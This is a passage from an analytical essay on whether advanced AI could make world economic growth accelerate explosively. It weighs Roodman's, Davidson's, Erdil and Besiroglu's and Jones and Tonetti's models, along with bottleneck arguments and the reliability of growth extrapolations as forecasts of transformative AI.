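If growth accelerated smoothly, a fitted curve gives a date, although the recent slowdown still has to be explained. If it jumped, history gives no date but doesn't rule out another jump. Garfinkel thinks that, on the jump account alone, the probability of at least one more jump, with no deadline, is above 50%, though lower than a smooth curve would suggest. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are in the past.

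In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky considers how his case for transformative AI this century would change if growth had not accelerated smoothly. He thinks the data are ambiguous but fit smooth acceleration reasonably well. If better data ruled it out, he would use Hanson's growth modes instead, which also suggest a good chance of explosive growth this century. He would keep his conclusions but consider the arguments for them somewhat weaker. His argument that AI could cause explosive growth relies mainly on economic theory, so it would lose only some historical support. The forecast based on growth modes is less secure because, as he says, there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern.

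The chance of another jump by 2100 depends on whether jumps are expected once in so many years or once in so many doublings of output, as one commenter on Garfinkel's post notes. Counting farming and industry as two jumps in 12,000 years gives a chance of about 1% by 2100. But GWP has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE, which gives a 13% chance per doubling. At 3% growth, the economy will double about three more times by 2100, so the chance of a jump is roughly 35%. History can't settle which method to use, and two events are too few to make either figure reliable. The higher figure also rests on the assumption that jumps depend on economic growth rather than the passage of time, which is close to the assumption Garfinkel questions in the smooth account.

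## Whether advanced AI would make growth accelerate again

We can't tell from historical growth rates whether growth will accelerate again, so a lot depends on why it accelerated in the past and why it stopped accelerating. Davidson offers one explanation for both. Until about 1880, better ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Then, during the demographic transition, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children even though their incomes were rising. Higher output no longer led to more people, and within a few decades growth in the most advanced economies had stopped accelerating.

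Economists call an input to production accumulable if its quantity rises when output rises. Machines are accumulable because people invest part of what they produce in building more of them. Technology is accumulable because output funds research. Labour was also accumulable until the demographic transition. While all three inputs rose together, each round of growth was proportionally larger than the last. Machines and technology alone could not sustain this acceleration. With a fixed number of workers, each new machine adds less than the one before, because eventually, as Davidson puts it, the workers have their hands full with the machines they already run. Growth settled at a rate that depended on how quickly the number of researchers rose, as in Charles Jones's semi-endogenous model.

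AI that could replace workers would make it possible again to turn more output into more labour. Businesses could use their revenue to buy more computers and robots, which would produce more output and more ideas, and the extra output would pay for still more machines. A loop of this kind made growth accelerate before 1880, so Davidson expects by default that it would do so again.

The explanation fits the timing well, and *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds that no leading economy has sustained growth much faster than the highest rates of population growth, about 3% a year. But economists already knew the growth record when they developed the theory, so the fit is not a strong test of it. Some economists think institutions such as laws and governments matter more than the number of people having ideas. If they are right, a larger workforce of machines might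 not be enough to make growth accelerate again.

Davidson's second argument doesn't use ancient history, so the poor quality of the early population figures doesn't weaken it. He took models that economists had designed to explain steady modern growth and changed one assumption, so that machines could substitute very well for workers. Most of the models then produced explosive growth.

### When machines do all the work

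The simplest version needs only two quantities. Suppose machines can do every job, including building more machines. If *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is the level of technology, then doubling the machines doubles output, *Y*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*

Suppose also that people invest a constant share *s* of output in additional machines, after replacing the ones that wear out. The stock of machines then increases each year by

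d*K*/d*t* = *s* × *Y* = *s* × *A* × *K*

Dividing by *K* shows that the stock grows at the rate *s* × *A*. Output grows at this rate plus the growth rate of technology, *g*_A:

*g*_Y = *g*_A + *s* × *A*

In an economy that depends on human workers, a one-off improvement in technology raises the level of output but doesn't permanently change its growth rate. If machines replace those workers, the same improvement permanently raises the growth rate, because better machines can be used to build more machines faster. Growth therefore accelerates even if technology improves at a constant rate.

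The table shows an invented example in which $1 of machines initially produces $0.50 of output a year, people invest a tenth of output in more machines, and technology improves by 2% a year.

| Years after full automation | Yearly output per $1 of machines | Growth in machines | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.50 | 5% | 7% |
| 35 | $1.00 | 10% | 12% |
| 70 | $2.00 | 20% | 22% |
| 105 | $4.00 | 40% | 42% |

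Growth accelerates throughout but takes about 87 years to reach 30%, so it is easier to show that growth would accelerate than that it would soon become explosive. In the models that Trammell and Korinek review, self-replicating machines raise growth dramatically, but how much depends on what the machines cost and how much they produce.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the effect of cost. They assumed that technology stood still and that output came from workers and ordinary capital, with AI systems able to serve as workers. Using rough figures for the American economy, they found that growth would exceed 30% a year if

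*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

where *c* is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work and *s* is the share of output that people save and invest. To estimate *c*, they took a figure of 10^15 operations a second for the human brain, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. Hardware that could perform 2 × 10^18 operations a year cost about a dollar, so a machine worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, growth becomes explosive if people save at least 20% of output. Western countries have saved about that much in the past, and Japan, China and Singapore have saved considerably more.

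The result depends heavily on the cost of a machine worker. Growth is proportional to *s* / *c*^0.7, where *s* is the saving rate and *c* is that cost, so if a machine worker cost $150,000 instead of $15,000, saving 20% would give growth of only about 6%, before allowing for wear. An error that large is quite possible, because nobody knows whether AI software can match the brain's efficiency. The calculation also assumes that the prices of chips and electricity would not change with demand. However, it leaves out improvements in hardware and other technology, which would raise growth. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years between investment and the arrival of new machines reduced growth only slightly.

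Machines that can replace workers can presumably also replace researchers, which would speed up technology itself. Erdil and Besiroglu show when the combination is enough to make growth accelerate. Let *β* be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines rises by 1%. In Jones's model, 1% more research eventually improves technology by *λ* / (1 − *φ*) per cent, where *λ* allows for duplicated work and *φ* for the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Growth accelerates if

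*λ* / (1 − *φ*) + *β* > 1

If output rises by 1%, people can afford 1% more machines and 1% more research. The extra machines raise output by a further *β*%, and the extra research raises it by a further *λ* / (1 − *φ*)%. If these add up to more than 1%, each round of growth is larger than the last. The economy then follows an equation of the same form as Roodman's.

Bloom and colleagues' data imply a value of about 0.32 for the research term, and growth accelerates if the sum of this term and *β* exceeds 1. With human workers, *β* is roughly 0.3, so the sum is about 0.6 and growth doesn't accelerate. If machines do all the work, *β* is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Growth would still accelerate with any *β* above about 0.68, so machines need not be able to expand every part of production. Ideas have become much harder to find, but on these figures the difficulty isn't rising fast enough to prevent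 an acceleration once output can buy labour. However, the estimate of 0.32 comes from research by people and may not hold for a workforce thousands of times larger.

### When AI improves only AI software

AI might start a smaller feedback loop well before it can do every job. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems that are good at AI research would enlarge the research workforce, which would then develop better systems. Chip design already works a little like this, since engineers design faster chips using software that runs on existing fast ones. But chip design has continued to need people, and its feedback loop has not led to runaway progress.

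Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, with a fixed amount of hardware. If *A* is the efficiency of the software, doubling *A* lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. The number of researchers is then proportional to *A*, and Jones's equation for the growth rate of technology becomes

*g*_A = constant × *A*^*λ* / *A*^(1 − *φ*)

Progress accelerates only if *λ* is greater than 1 − *φ*, because only then does the top of the fraction grow faster than the bottom. Equivalently, the ratio *λ* / (1 − *φ*) must be greater than 1. This condition is much harder to meet than the one for the whole economy, because the loop gets no help from investment in machines. The ratio is 0.32 for American research in general, and at that value a loop confined to software would fade out.

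AI software may be different. Tadepalli's central estimate of the ratio is 1.07, equivalent to his finding that doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52. By his formula, unless research tasks that only people can do are the tighter limit, each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate of AI technology by about 5% at the central estimate. Each doubling would cut the rate by about a third at the bottom of the interval and nearly triple it at the top.

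Tadepalli also argues that efficiency isn't enough, and in his own model AI must become capable of a growing share of research tasks as well. In the standard model, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one, but he doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could have done the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Without better capability, the tasks that only people can do delay the rest. Efficiency must still improve because the fixed supply of computing power gets spread over more tasks as AI takes them on. His estimate for capability is 3.45 on a scale where progress must again exceed 1, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of his simulations.

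Another possible limit is how many researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard models have no such limit, so going from a million researchers to two million speeds up progress by the same proportion as going from ten to twenty. But a project can be divided into only so many separate pieces, and somebody has to put the results together. Epoch AI still considers a technological explosion probable after research is automated, but thinks this constraint could delay it.

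Better software could also speed up growth outside AI companies, which could in turn speed up AI progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

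Suppose, as a simplified example, that each 1% improvement in AI software speeds up software research enough to produce a further 0.9% improvement. The successive gains shrink, and the loop fades. If the same 1% also leads to better chips and higher output, and these allow a further 0.2% improvement, the total is 1.1% and the gains grow. A software loop that is slightly too weak on its own could therefore become self-sustaining with a small contribution from the rest of the economy.

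Davidson and colleagues matched a simulation to recent trends in AI and assumed that software research was fully automated and other sectors were 5% automated. The simulation reached a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, and its prediction of infinite growth has the same weakness as Roodman's. The 5% figure is the most interesting part, because it means that robots need not take over most physical work first. But full automation of software research is a very demanding assumption, since OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind its models.

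The strength of the economic feedback is largely unknown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a related model, leaves the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback to be estimated in future work. The six-year figure is better read as an illustration of how fast the feedback loop could run than as a measurement.

### How a few tasks can hold back the rest

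The case for acceleration is weaker if some tasks still need people. "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, treats AI as the latest stage in a long process of automation. In its model, growth could explode if AI automated all production and all research, but it could also stay modest even if nearly everything were automated, because of an effect economists associate with William Baumol. When an industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. The industries that improve slowly then make up more and more of the economy, which limits overall growth.

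Farming is the clearest example. Benjamin Jones, who later reviewed Davidson's study, notes that in 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Agriculture was once about half of the American economy but is now a couple of per cent, so another productivity gain that large would hardly affect total output.

How much a few slow tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is above 1, an economy can get by with more of what it makes easily. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and a shortage of one limits the value of all the others. At an elasticity of 0.5, with equally important tasks, the formula is

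1/*Y* = the average of 1/*y* over all tasks

where *y* is the output of each task. Suppose every task starts with an output of 1, so total output is also 1. AI then makes output unlimited in 90% of tasks, for which 1/*y* becomes zero. The other 10% still have an output of 1, so the average is 0.1 and total output is 10. Unlimited output in nine-tenths of the economy has made it only ten times larger.

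A tenfold increase in output over 20 years is growth of about 12% a year. Over nine years it is about 29% a year, just below the threshold for explosive growth. A bottleneck like this limits the size of the boom more than its speed, because further progress in the automated tasks adds nothing once the tasks that haven't been automated are the only constraint.

The figure of ten assumes that people whose tasks are automated don't move to the remaining tasks. If they all did, each remaining task would have ten times as many workers and could produce ten times as much, making total output 100 times larger. Tadepalli's formula for the ceiling on AI research also gives 100. The table compares the two assumptions, again with an elasticity of 0.5.

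| Share of tasks with unlimited output | Total output if the other tasks produce the same as before | Total output if all workers move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

A hundredfold increase over 20 years would mean growth of 26% a year. The actual gain would probably fall in between, because not every accountant can retrain as a nurse and some of the remaining tasks will need more than extra workers.

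The elasticity between tasks matters just as much. With 90% of tasks automated and the others unchanged, total output would roughly double at an elasticity of 0.25 and increase a thousandfold at 0.75. Economists can't measure it precisely enough to rule out either modest or enormous gains. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which is a related but different quantity.

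### What past automation implies

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimated how much of past growth came from automation. They found that at the level of individual tasks, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. They also calculated that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, productivity growth in American businesses up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, even though machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did.

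They used these results to simulate two futures. In both, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates for at least 50 years. If AI continues the historical pattern, the growth rate reaches only 2.5% by 2075, which would be hard to distinguish from steady growth. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040, higher than China's average during its boom.

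Jones and Tonetti emphasise that even the second explosion is slow to arrive, because it happens only after people's last essential task has been automated. They call these tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones gives an example from research. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He thinks the large gains will come late, because growth will accelerate only when the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

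But growth could accelerate before every task is automated. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, people always have some tasks left, but the share of tasks they do can keep shrinking. As the table shows, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the ceiling on output 10-fold or 100-fold, depending on whether workers move. If the share left to people shrinks fast enough, the ceiling stays ahead of output as both rise. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

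The dates from Jones and Tonetti's simulations deserve little confidence. They label the paper preliminary, and they judged which tasks had been automated in each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an earlier version, in which output would be 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become noticeable some time after 2100. In the current version, output becomes infinite in about 35 years. The two versions may describe different scenarios, but a date that differs this much between them isn't a firm result. The historical finding that automation drives productivity growth seems more reliable.

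Coey thinks economists and AI optimists disagree largely because economists take bottlenecks more seriously. Bayesian Investor, who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, attributes the difference to automation happening sooner than Charles Jones allows. Both explanations could be right, because bottlenecks matter most while automation is incomplete. Someone who expects AI to do nearly everything by 2035 has less reason to worry about them in 2040.

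### Benjamin Jones's review and Davidson's replies

In his review of Davidson's study, Benjamin Jones called 30% growth very unlikely but gave no probability. He first questioned the argument that growth has risen tenfold before. The ratio depends on the starting rate, which was close to zero for most of history. If the starting rate is 0.03% instead of 0.3%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and nobody would conclude that 300% growth is plausible. He preferred to say that growth has risen by about 3 percentage points, which is no precedent for a rise of nearly 30 points.

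Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive and said he was now less inclined to rely on it. But he repeated his study's argument that similar reasoning would once have ruled out 3% growth. He also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of the economy, which would exclude starting rates near zero.

Jones calculates that 30% annual growth would make people 1,000 times richer after 25 years, though the correct figure is about 700. American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation. Such growth would require enormous amounts of new infrastructure and equipment, and owners and workers in the old industries would try to block it. Most people already live in countries that haven't managed to adopt existing technology, where incomes are between a fifth and a twentieth of those in the most advanced countries, and sometimes a hundredth.

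This objection is strong against 25 years of such growth but weaker against a short burst. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive if gross world product in a single year is more than 30% above its previous peak. A few years of rapid automation could meet that threshold.

Davidson replied that incomes could rise a long way without much new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, compared with a world average income of about $10,000. If everybody could live like that, average income would be 100 times higher, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth. This seems too optimistic. People who consume that much spend a good deal on things that can't be multiplied, such as houses in the best locations, and supplying the rest to eight billion people would surely need many more factories and power stations.

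Davidson's other suggestion is more convincing. If AI matched the best human experts, companies could run as many copies as their computers allowed and provide far more medical advice, teaching, legal work and software. AI could also guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. Regulators might insist on a qualified person, but that person might only sign off on work that AI had done. Places with looser rules would prosper, and others would feel pressure to copy them. Davidson accepts that expert advice would become a smaller part of the economy as it got cheaper, but he thinks it is scarce enough now for the gains to be very large before that happens.

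Jones doubted that more machines would help with many of the things people want. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. Faster travel requires a new kind of vehicle, so AI would have to speed up invention as well as production. Invention often depends on experiments, which take time. An AI system that needed a larger particle collider to choose between its theories would have to wait for one to be built.

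Jones's best evidence is the record of computing. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year for decades, and computers have taken over many tasks in both production and research. Yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. This shows that explosive progress in one technology can leave the economy's growth rate unchanged. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do almost all work, because computers left most thinking and nearly all practical judgement to people. Jones also saw no sign that machine learning was close to taking over general cognitive work. That part of his case is weaker now that AI models complete software tasks that take a skilled person a working day or more.

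### Regulation, land and energy

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth and found none decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warned against placing much confidence in that estimate because it applies economic models well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

Regulation could be a serious obstacle to explosive growth. Governments could restrict the training of AI systems or forbid their use in particular jobs, but to prevent explosive growth altogether they would probably have to cooperate worldwide for a long time. Any country that dropped out could gain a great deal. And as better algorithms and hardware make a given system cheaper to train, governments would have to control more and more companies and countries.

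Rules looser than a worldwide ban are much easier to imagine, and they could still keep growth well below 30% for years. A task that the law reserves for people becomes a bottleneck, just like one that machines can't do. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, laws that protected a tenth of tasks would limit the gain to between 10-fold and 100-fold. Ordinary licensing rules for doctors, builders and teachers could have the same effect, even if no government intended to limit growth.

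Physical inputs are harder to judge. Land is nearly fixed, and power stations and chip factories take years to build. At 30% growth a year, output rises tenfold in about nine years. By then, the world would have to produce ten times as much energy, use a tenth as much for each unit of output, or do some of both. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise such limits rarely calculate how much growth they would permit, and that a limit that stops growth after a 1,000-fold increase is no argument against an explosion. That is fair, but the lack of a calculation doesn't show that the limits are distant. Their condition for acceleration also treats *β* as constant. If energy or land became scarce and nothing could replace it, *β* would fall as the economy grew, and acceleration could stop.

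Another objection is that some people might prefer goods and services from other people, such as live music or childcare. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection often underestimates how flexibly advanced AI could substitute for human workers. The objection would matter most if people spent a growing share of their income on human services as everything else got cheaper, which is Baumol's effect.

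Growth theory is useful for predicting what would happen if AI could replace most workers, but not for predicting when such AI will arrive. In the simplest model, the acceleration begins in whatever year machines become able to do every job. Davidson and colleagues' six years start when software research is fully automated. Jones and Tonetti do calculate calendar dates, but their date of 2060 depends on the assumption that the whole economy will automate as fast as the computer industry. Someone who accepts all these equations could still expect transformative AI in 2035 or 2135, depending on what they believe about AI.

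## Whether growth extrapolations can say when transformative AI will come

Growth theory can't predict when machines will be able to replace most workers, so some people have tried to estimate the date from past economic growth. They start from Roodman's model, which gives even odds that world output will be growing by 30% a year by 2043. They argue that AI is the only plausible cause of such growth, so transformative AI should arrive by about then.

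The argument is attractive because it avoids technical disputes about AI, such as what language models can do or how much computation a brain performs. But the date it gives is only as reliable as the growth curve it extrapolates. Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", both worked through the argument and advised against relying on it.

### Reading a date off Roodman's chart

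Kokotajlo started from Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that raises world growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year. An economy growing that fast more than doubles in four years, so he looked for the point at which output begins to double that quickly. He estimated the dates by drawing lines with a ruler on Roodman's published chart. On the median path, gross world product (GWP) reaches ten times its 2019 level around 2040 and doubles between about 2037 and 2040. He therefore put transformative AI at about 2037.

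In Roodman's growth equation without random shocks, growth reaches 20% a year about nine years before output becomes infinite. If output becomes infinite in 2047, growth would reach 20% a year in about 2038.

Kokotajlo also estimated the chance of an earlier date. About 20% of the simulated paths had become nearly infinite by 2040, and about 10% by 2037. He moved both dates ten years earlier, which gave a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2027. He admitted that this adjustment was perhaps too hasty.

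He had made the calculation out of curiosity and did not think anyone should use it to predict AI. One reason was that models like Cotra's use more relevant information, such as the cost of computing power. The other was that growth was faster than the growth model predicted until about 1970 and has been slower since. The definition may also identify the wrong moment, because someone planning for AI needs to know when it will be too late to influence the outcome, which could be several years before or after the economy speeds up.

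If Kokotajlo had to use the model, he would move the median well past 2037 and widen the range of dates. He thought growth would probably stay slow for now but could switch at any time to a faster rate than the model predicts, in which case transformative AI would be imminent. He added that transformative AI might itself cause the switch. If so, the two would come at the same time, and the growth curve could not be used to predict when.

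### A date that keeps receding

The first of Davidson's four objections is that anyone who had used this reasoning over the past few decades would have been misled, because the model's predicted date of 30% growth has kept moving later. Kokotajlo compares the recent delays to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away. Throughout the twentieth century, the data available at the time implied a growth explosion in the first half of the twenty-first.

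Adding the data from 2000 to 2019 moved Roodman's median date for infinite output from 2031 to 2047. If the date kept moving later at that pace, it would arrive in about 2196. This figure illustrates how slowly the predicted date has been getting closer and is not a forecast.

Some movement in the predicted date is normal, because new data should change a forecast and bad luck can delay growth in any model with random shocks. But if the model were right, new data would bring the date forward about as often as they pushed it back. A long run of delays suggests that the model's equation leaves something out.

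The date also depends heavily on the most recent figure for GWP. Roodman used the same fitted model to calculate when output would become infinite from different starting points. The median year was 1527 when starting from the size of the economy in 10,000 BCE and 2047 when starting from its size in 2019.

### Starting from actual growth

The model uses the size of the economy in 2019 but does not separately account for how fast it was growing, so its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%. Growth averaged about 3% in the twentieth century, and the economy of 2020 was far larger than that century's average, so the fitted relationship puts growth in 2020 well above 3%. But the leading economies had recently been growing by about 2% a year, and the world economy by about 3.5%.

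The time left before output becomes infinite is 1/(*B* × *g*) years, so halving the growth rate *g* doubles the wait. The two middle columns of the table follow from the growth equation with *B* at 0.55 and no random shocks. The last column gives the median dates Davidson found when he adjusted Roodman's full model.

| Growth assumed for 2020 | Years until output becomes infinite | Growth reaches 30%, by the equation | Growth reaches 30%, by Davidson's estimates |
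|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 26 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 52 | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 91 | 2105 | about 2110 or later |

The two sets of dates agree well, given that Davidson's include chance events. He adjusted to 2% in two ways. Multiplying the model's growth rate by 2/7 at every step gives 2110. The other method, which he calls a growth multiplier, gives dates between 2120 and 2140, depending on an arbitrary choice of timescale.

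The wait gets so much longer because the early stages of acceleration are the slowest. The growth rate has to double 1.8 times to get from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to reach 24%, which is well within Cotra's range for transformative AI. Roodman's model starts at 7%, halfway there in doublings. But the first half takes about 65 years in the equation and the second only 18, so starting at 7% removes nearly four-fifths of the wait.

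This problem is larger than the uncertainty Roodman reports. His 95% range for the year of infinite output extends 16 years either way, but halving the initial growth rate moves that year by 26 years. The uncertainty in *B* matters much less. At 3.5% growth, moving *B* up or down by one standard error changes the wait from 52 years to 48 or 57.

It isn't obvious which starting rate is better. The 3.5% figure measures GWP growth, which is what the model describes, but it includes catch-up growth in poorer countries, which can't continue indefinitely. The 2% figure better represents the countries where a new kind of growth would presumably begin. Davidson doesn't claim that either adjustment improves the model, and he notes that both may overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow. For the next few decades, though, he gives the adjusted versions more weight than the original.

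One reader of Davidson's argument suggested that growth might be faster than the statistics show. Official figures adjust for changes in prices, which is hard to do for new products. The iPhone, for example, had no price in 2000 because it didn't exist. If statisticians have missed much of the value of new products, the economy may have been accelerating all along. Davidson doubted this because the same problem affects figures for the 1700s and 1800s, so correcting it might not raise recent growth relative to earlier growth. Also, economists' estimates of what people would pay for free services such as email and social media have been too small to make much difference.

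### A feedback loop that AI would have to restart

A more basic problem would remain even if the model matched today's growth rate, because Roodman's equation assumes that higher output still leads to a larger workforce. On Davidson's account, that feedback ended with the demographic transition, and the equation can't predict when AI or anything else will restore it.

Early in his research, Davidson thought Roodman's model deserved more weight than standard forecasts because it explained growth instead of assuming a constant rate, and because it used far more data. He changed his mind when he concluded that semi-endogenous models such as Charles Jones's could explain both the acceleration before 1900 and the steady growth afterwards. He now trusts those models by default, and they predict a gradual slowdown if world population levels off. He would switch to Roodman's model if output began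 to determine the size of the workforce again.

On this reading, the original model is still useful, but Davidson suggests that it is better suited to estimating how fast the economy could grow if the population were as large as output could support. The 7% figure would then describe a world with many more people, and the model might give a rough idea of what happens after AI restarts the feedback.

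As Davidson accepts, the forecast does not strictly depend on population, because GWP is the only quantity in the equation. In Roodman's more detailed model, which treats population and technology separately, growth can accelerate even if the population stays constant. But that requires more extreme values for the other parameters, and such values are hard to reconcile with a century in which growth in the leading countries did not accelerate.

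Roodman's better reply is that population doesn't explain the modern record very well either. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at nearly the same rate. This is a fair reason to doubt Davidson's account of the past, and Roodman could still be right that steady growth is only a pause. But it doesn't justify the projected date, because the equation gives no length for a pause.

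Davidson's remaining objection is that growth driven by AI would differ from the growth recorded in the data. The past feedback loop worked through population, probably with help from several one-off improvements in institutions around the time of the industrial revolution. The new loop would work through AI systems that become more capable as well as more numerous. The similarity between the loops is some reason to expect both to make growth accelerate, but not to expect them to run at the same speed.

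Several of the differences could be large. People take about twenty years to raise and educate, whereas anyone with enough computers can copy a trained AI system almost at once. Nobody knows how much it will cost to run an AI system as capable as a person, or how much harder it will be to build a more capable one. Ideas may get harder to find at a different rate when machines do the research, and people may not want to hand some tasks over to them. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for *B* describes societies of farmers and factory workers, and the value for an economy run by AI could be much higher or much lower.

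This objection to the 2037 date is weaker than the others because it mostly concerns what happens once AI is already doing much of the work. But it does make the model less useful for describing the explosion than it might seem.

### When an extrapolation is evidence

Forecasters can't avoid extrapolating, and a trend can be good evidence without a full explanation of its causes. Davidson's objections suggest some conditions that an extrapolation should meet before anyone relies on it for a date:

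- Whatever produced the trend is still operating.
- The fitted curve matches the present as well as the past.
- Earlier forecasts by the same method turned out roughly right.
- The method would have given a different answer if the hypothesis were false.

Extrapolating GWP does badly on the first three conditions, for the reasons Davidson gives. The fourth comes from the idea of a likelihood ratio. If a method would give a date near 2040 whether or not AI was about to transform the world, its answer is no evidence either way.

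Earlier extrapolations provide something close to a test of the method. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling, and proposed a general law of accelerating progress. He later extended the law to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1960 von Foerster fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who traced increasing complexity back to the Big Bang, expects humans to merge with machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. Roodman's median date for economic output reaching infinity is 2047.

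Adams made his prediction decades before anyone built an electronic computer. If the same kind of extrapolation gave a date in the first half of this century when there was no AI to extrapolate, getting such a date today provides very little evidence about AI. The agreement between the dates may show how regular the acceleration in growth was, but only up to the middle of the twentieth century, and Adams's deadline has already passed.

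### Whether trends in AI do better

Forecasts based on AI itself also extend trends, so they should meet the same conditions. There is good evidence on how well extending trends predicts the progress of technology in general. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past date, they predicted later costs using only data from the previous few years. They then compared more than 6,000 of these predictions with the actual costs.

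Their method extends the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, so it assumes that costs fall by a steady percentage. Suppose a forecaster uses *m* yearly changes to predict *τ* years ahead. Unpredictable ups and downs accumulate over those years and contribute a squared error proportional to *τ*. The estimated trend will also be slightly wrong, and this mistake gets larger with every year of the forecast, which contributes *τ*²/*m*. The expected squared error is therefore roughly proportional to

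*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The actual errors grew with time roughly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as big because good and bad years tend to come in runs. In forecasts of more than 11 years, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though there were fewer cases to judge from. Trends did sometimes break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

These results can be roughly applied to AI using METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, which begin in 2019 and so give about seven yearly changes. With *m* at 7, the formula gives a typical error of about 2.5 times the normal yearly fluctuation for a four-year forecast and 4.9 times for a ten-year one. Doubling the squared errors raises these to about 3.5 and 7. In the five fastest-improving technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, which include transistors and DNA sequencing,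 the yearly fluctuation was between 50% and 100% of a normal year's progress. If AI is similar, a four-year forecast would typically be wrong by about two to three and a half years of progress, and a ten-year forecast by about three and a half to seven.

The calculation may be too generous to AI forecasts. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which are easier to define than the difficulty of a task. They also dropped the 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, such as nuclear power. They judged this from each technology's whole history, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would last.

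Still, AI trends come closer to meeting the conditions than GWP does. Companies are still driving the trend by adding computing power and improving their algorithms, though this could weaken if spending slowed. METR's curve matches recent models. The record of past forecasts is mixed. Cotra expected much slower growth in effective computing power than occurred, while "AI 2027" seems to have overestimated how reliably AI would handle real research tasks. And if the technology had stalled, measured abilities would have stopped rising and the predicted dates would have moved later.

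That last advantage is limited, because a longer time horizon on METR's tests is not the same as transformative AI. The trend can be reliable evidence about when AI will complete month-long programming tasks but much weaker evidence about when the economy will grow by 20% a year.

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, are more critical of the whole practice. They argue that disagreements about transformative AI are mostly about how history and technology work, not about technical facts. They say that justifying the belief that such AI is coming soon requires showing that machine intelligence is possible and that we could recognise it, that the process of history stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. They think people underestimate how much argument this requires, especially from those who call the outcome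 inevitable.

Their criticism also applies to sceptics who fit curves, because predicting a plateau can be as risky as predicting an explosion. The physicist Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth which looks exponential usually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which later levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72% of people, though he said the prediction was not meant to be scientific. In the United States, internet use has since reached about 92% and is still rising.

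Fisher and Severini make a convincing case against treating transformative AI as inevitable, but a weaker one against treating it as likely, and they accept that the claim that it is likely is easier to defend. The record of 53 technologies also shows that technological trends have some predictive value. It supports forecasts for individual technologies over ten or twenty years, with wide margins of error. Extrapolations of the entire economy have no comparable record, because there is only one world economy and it has not yet grown explosively.

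### What weight remains

Kokotajlo thinks the long-run growth record still has one use, as a reply to people who dismiss transformative AI as too improbable to take seriously because they think it would be unprecedented or contrary to every historical trend. The record shows that the growth rate has risen enormously before.

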